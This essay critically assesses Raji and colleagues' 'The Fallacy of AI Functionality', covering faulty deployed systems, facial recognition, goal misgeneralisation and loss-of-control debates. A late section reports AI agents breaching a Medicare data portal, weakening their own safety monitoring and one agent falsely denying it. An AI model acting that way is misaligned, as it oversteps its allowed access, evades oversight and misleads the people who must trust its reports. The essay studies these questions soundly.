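The paper's argument is simplest for a product that does nothing useful, but many of the products in these cases have some use. Workado's detector may have been good at academic essays, and Autopilot may be helpful on a highway. Someone must then decide how well the product has to work and for what purpose, which brings back the weighing of costs and benefits that Raji and colleagues hoped to avoid. They acknowledge that product liability involves comparing the harm a product does with the cost of improving or testing it. Their "much simpler calculation" seems right for software that is supposed to detect criminality from a face, but it doesn't settle much about a product like the first Epic sepsis model, whose alarms were right about one time in eight.

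A system can also work for the organisation that runs it while failing the people it is used to assess. Raji and colleagues describe an automated welfare system in Indiana, part of a $1.4 billion contract, that increased denials of applications by 54 percent. The governor stuck with it. A state that mainly wants to spend less on welfare could count those denials as a success.

The law tends to favour the buyer in such cases. Indiana became unhappy with the system, cancelled the contract and won $78 million in damages from IBM, the main contractor. But applicants who had wrongly lost benefits could not sue over a contract they had never signed. Product liability can cover people who didn't buy the product, but usually only for physical injury or property damage. Due process is a better fit, but it only restrains governments, so it would not help someone turned down by a private landlord's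 screening software.

### When the product improves

An objection that a product doesn't work also loses force as the product improves. Facial recognition is the clearest example. Raji and colleagues mention a trial by New York's transit authority with a reported error rate of 100 percent, and anyone could oppose that system without having a view on privacy. But in 2014, the best software tested by NIST, the US standards institute, failed to find the right person in about 4 percent of searches. By 2018, that had fallen to 0.2 percent, in a database of 26.6 million photographs, and the leading products in NIST's tests still fail in well under 1 percent of searches when the photographs are good.

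Police have nevertheless continued to arrest the wrong people. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after facial recognition software returned him as a possible match and the victim picked him out of a set of photos. He was about eight inches taller than the man she had described, and his phone records placed him miles away. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

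These facts are compatible, because NIST's figures describe searches for people who are in the database. Police often search for someone who isn't, and if the software simply returns the most similar faces, everyone it returns will be innocent. A stricter similarity threshold helps, but large databases contain many lookalikes. If a stranger's photograph passes the threshold only once in a million comparisons, a search of 12 million photographs will still return about 12 strangers on average. Poor images, such as the "non-suitable" photographs that Las Vegas police used, make this worse.

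So the objection still applies even if the software improves, provided it is aimed at the whole procedure, including what officers do with a match. When Detroit settled a lawsuit in 2024 by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested four years earlier, it agreed that officers would no longer arrest people based on a facial recognition match alone, a rule that would be sensible however accurate the software became.

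Police might fix the procedure too, which would mostly remove the objection that the system fails. Other objections would get stronger, since software that never made a mistake could identify everyone at a protest. Raji and colleagues call functionality a "necessary first step" and a minimum requirement for wide use, so a product that works still has to be assessed for its effects on privacy, fairness and power.

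That answers the charge that "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" would endorse any AI that works, but it leaves a tactical problem for campaigners. If they spend years telling the public that facial recognition is inaccurate, the police can respond by citing a better test score. Campaigners who would oppose an accurate system should probably say so from the start.

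## Must AI work before it can be a catastrophic danger?

Some people fear that an AI system will become so capable that nobody can correct or stop it. Raji and colleagues discuss this fear, usually called loss of control, in a single paragraph and call it "extremely premature". They think it takes for granted that AI works, a fault it shares with the debates about ethics guidelines and hiring audits.

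### The argument in steps

1. People who fear loss of control imagine that somebody gives a powerful system a badly chosen objective, which it then carries out too well.
2. This presumes an industry that can make AI carry out any clearly declared objective, so that the main difficulty left is choosing a good one.
3. The industry can't do that, since many of its products fail at simple jobs.
4. So it is much too early for the fear.

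Raji and colleagues call such fears legitimate and don't rule out loss of control, but in 2022 they thought it uncontroversial that it was a long way off. That has since become controversial. According to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, some experts find loss of control implausible, some find it likely, and others think it deserves attention mainly because it would be so severe. Even a distant danger may be worth studying early if the research takes decades.

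### What crash investigators found

Raji had already made a more practical case against the way technical researchers think about AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a workshop paper probably written around 2020, compared a well-known list of technical safety problems with real failures, including two fatal car crashes.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified her as a pedestrian, and the test driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review their drivers' behaviour afterwards but rarely did. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, partly blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

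The Tesla crash happened in Florida in May 2016, three years before the one that led to the $243 million verdict. Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky and did not brake. The driver could have taken over at any time. Investigators concluded that he had relied too much on the system, and that monitoring his use of the steering wheel was a poor way to keep him engaged.

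Both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads, so they had good reason to expect the software to make mistakes. The arrangements for catching those mistakes also failed. Technical researchers had written about how to build systems that a person can safely interrupt, but the Tesla driver died even though the car was already such a system. Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety research pays too little attention to engineering practice and to the people around a system.

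This is probably the best version of the case against worrying about superintelligence, because it doesn't depend on AI staying incompetent. On this view, people die when companies neglect ordinary precautions, and a theory about a machine's goals won't fix that. In a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, *AI's Present Matters More Than Its Imagined Future*, Raji similarly urged lawmakers to concentrate on harms that AI was already doing. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, has argued much the same, as have the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna in Scientific American.

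But the Tesla crash also shows how a better system can be more dangerous than a worse one. A car that swerved every few minutes would have kept its driver alert. Autopilot worked well enough that the driver stopped paying attention, even though the car still needed supervision.

### Competence without obedience

The weakest step in the argument about loss of control is the second. To be dangerous in the way that many alignment researchers fear, a system has to be good at pursuing *some* goal. It doesn't have to be good at pursuing whatever goal its developers declare. (Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.)

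No published reply seems to address this passage of the paper directly, but research on "goal misgeneralisation" is in effect an answer to it. In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play a video game in which the only reward came from reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers had rewarded exactly what they wanted, but the agent had learned something else that coincided with it during training. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem,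 so it was easy to fix for anyone who knew to vary the coin's position.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that distinguishes this kind of failure from incompetence. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and learned to do so by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did little. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles, collecting repeated penalties and scoring worse than it would have by moving at random.

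Both agents failed to do their job, so neither was functional in the sense used in "The Fallacy of AI Functionality". But only the agent following the wrong bot showed much capability, and that capability made it do worse. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks drawn from earlier classifications, has separate entries for AI that pursues its own goals and AI that lacks capability or robustness. The distinction is also missing from Karpf's *Two failure modes of emerging technologies*, which contrasts imagining that a technology works as advertised with imagining that it breaks down. Alignment researchers worry about a technology that is powerful and doesn't work as advertised.

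So they mostly agree with Raji and colleagues that the industry can't reliably make AI carry out declared goals, and that is why they are worried. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that an AI can learn the wrong goal even if its developers specify the right one perfectly. Raji and colleagues' description better fits an older thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips turns nearly everything on Earth into paperclips, though even that machine only needs to be good at one thing.

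The reply shows that the fear is coherent, but not that it is warranted yet, since an agent that runs past a coin is not dangerous. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also raises the practical objection that, in real settings, a wrong goal often makes a system visibly bad at its job, and developers are unlikely to release such a system.

The cases that Raji and colleagues collected make this less reassuring, because companies and governments released many systems that worked badly. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) come closest to a direct reply in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They cite "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" and consider whether failures like those it describes would discourage companies from deploying systems that plan and act with less human instruction. They think not, because hype and heavy investment encourage deployment.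 Their answer doesn't address Raji and colleagues' passage on loss of control, but it weakens the practical objection.

### Evidence from old models

A year before the paper, the computer scientist Samuel Bowman warned in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that researchers were describing language systems as less able than they were. He calls this underclaiming and thinks it is often a well-meant reaction to hype.

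One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 study in which small additions to a text caused the best reading-comprehension systems to make mistakes. On the harder of the study's two tests, the best system's score fell from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer system scored 69 on the same test, but researchers kept citing the old result as a fact about current AI. Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference, and none of them covered a model released after the summer of 2019. He adds that developers deliberately carry over successes, but not failures, from one generation of models to the next, so old failures are a poorer guide to what future models will do than old successes are.

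This does little to weaken the paper's main claim. Someone wrongly accused by MIDAS is no better off because a laboratory has a better model, and the old Epic sepsis model was still in use years after its replacement came out. But the argument about loss of control uses the failures of products in benefit offices and hospitals to judge what the AI industry can build, and those are largely different systems.

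Bowman also argues that critics are less persuasive when they understate what a system can do. An operator who can see that a system works for its purposes has little reason to trust a critic who calls it useless, and will probably ignore that critic's accurate warnings that it harms other people. This seems most likely where the operator benefits and the harm falls on others, as with Indiana's welfare system. Bowman calls hype harmful too, and he thanks Raji, among others, for conversations that helped him develop his ideas.

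### Useless and harmful at once

In The Philosophical Salon in 2026, the writer Francesco D'Isa objected that Bender and Hanna call AI useless in their 2025 book *The AI Con* while describing at length how it has taken work from translators, illustrators and editors. He argued that the two claims depend on incompatible premises, because nobody would want the output if it were really worthless.

The person who buys an AI system is often not the person it hurts. Michigan, for example, wanted MIDAS and celebrated its results. One of D'Isa's own examples is Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine that stopped taking submissions after a flood of stories written with ChatGPT. The number of stories was enough to cause this, regardless of their quality.

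D'Isa anticipates part of this answer. He says that if people adopt useless tools because they are credulous, the problem is with the whole species and a book won't fix it. But buyers can be misled about a particular product without being credulous in general. His stronger point is that many users routinely pick out good answers and discard bad ones. If a publisher keeps buying machine translations after reading them, the translations presumably meet some standard, even if it is lower than a translator's. D'Isa also admits that some employers blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, so job losses are weak evidence that AI works.

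The charge would apply to anyone who held both that AI never works and that it is about to replace most workers, but it doesn't easily apply to "The Fallacy of AI Functionality", which says that deployed systems *often* fail.

### Does AI work now?

The best recent evidence shows that AI agents still fall short of human professionals on most freelance projects but are clearly improving. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent managed 2.5 percent. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

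In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. When staff graded the work by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem if people ask them to check their own work.

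A customer who needs dependable professional work therefore still has good reason to ask whether AI works. But that is a much higher standard than the one MIDAS failed to meet. And anyone who used that 2.5 percent in late 2025 to argue that agents were too incompetent to worry about would have needed a new argument within about a year.

### Can an unreliable system be dangerous through competence?

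By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026). In June, one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of this until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026).

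OpenAI later described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

These incidents are hard to fit into the argument that AI must work before it can be dangerous. An agent that breaks into a government portal nobody wanted it to enter has failed at its job, but breaking in takes skill. Chan and colleagues pointed to this possibility in 2023. They note that the less a developer specifies about how to do a task, the more room a system has to find its own method, and they treat the resulting harms as different from those of ordinary bugs.

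The incidents are a long way from catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves "loss of control" for cases with no clear path to regaining it, and OpenAI was able to investigate these incidents and publish what it found. The 19 cases have the same weakness as the 283 behind the paper's taxonomy, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how many runs they came from. Unreliability also gives some protection if people are watching, which Uber's managers were not. An agent that usually failed when it tried to escape supervision would probably get caught.

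Loss of control may not require a highly intelligent AI. The same report describes a "passive" version, in which people hand important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee properly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that enough disruption can make people lose control even if no AI gains it. MIDAS, which decided fraud cases without human review, looks like a small and reversible example of the passive kind. On this view, people who fear losing control and people who are angry about broken software partly share a concern. But Raji and colleagues were writing about an agent that becomes too intelligent to control, and MIDAS is not evidence of that danger.

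### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Many critics would object to talk of superintelligence even if the idea were coherent, because they think it draws attention away from people AI is hurting today. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. Different groups read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits.

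According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, headlines about catastrophe made participants in the US and the UK more afraid of catastrophe, but they remained much more worried about present problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs. This is evidence against the idea that one fear displaces the other.

Critics, though, mostly worry about distracting governments rather than the public. Myers West was talking about the US Senate. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticizes where governments put their effort, citing the British institute set up to study extreme risks from AI. Legislators have limited time and agencies limited budgets, so catastrophe could crowd out other subjects even if voters can worry about both. An experiment with headlines can't show whether that has happened. Comparing hearings, staff and spending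 before and after 2023 would be more useful.

There is some evidence that present harms are easier to campaign on. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the subject affects people personally, such as jobs or mental health. They say that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation.

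Some policies serve both causes. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argued in TIME in 2023 that independent audits had already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also catch systems that subvert human control. Myers West is less keen on audits because they leave poorly funded outsiders to police some of the richest companies in the world. This disagreement is about whether audits are strong enough and doesn't depend on concerns about superintelligence.

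### Transformative AI without superintelligence

People can doubt superintelligence without claiming that AI fails. "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" (2022) credits the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan with popularising the term "snake oil" for AI products that can't do what their sellers claim. It also cites his work with Sayash Kapoor on flawed research that used machine learning to predict civil wars. In 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani called AI transformative and said they expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

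In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan nevertheless doubt that superintelligence is about to remake society. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which is consistent with what Epoch AI found in its own office. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this will lead to superintelligence.

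They may be wrong about how much slow-moving institutions will hold AI back, especially if agents can increasingly act without waiting for those institutions. Another jump in the Remote Labor Index would weaken the argument that there is nothing to fear because AI doesn't work, but it wouldn't refute their position.
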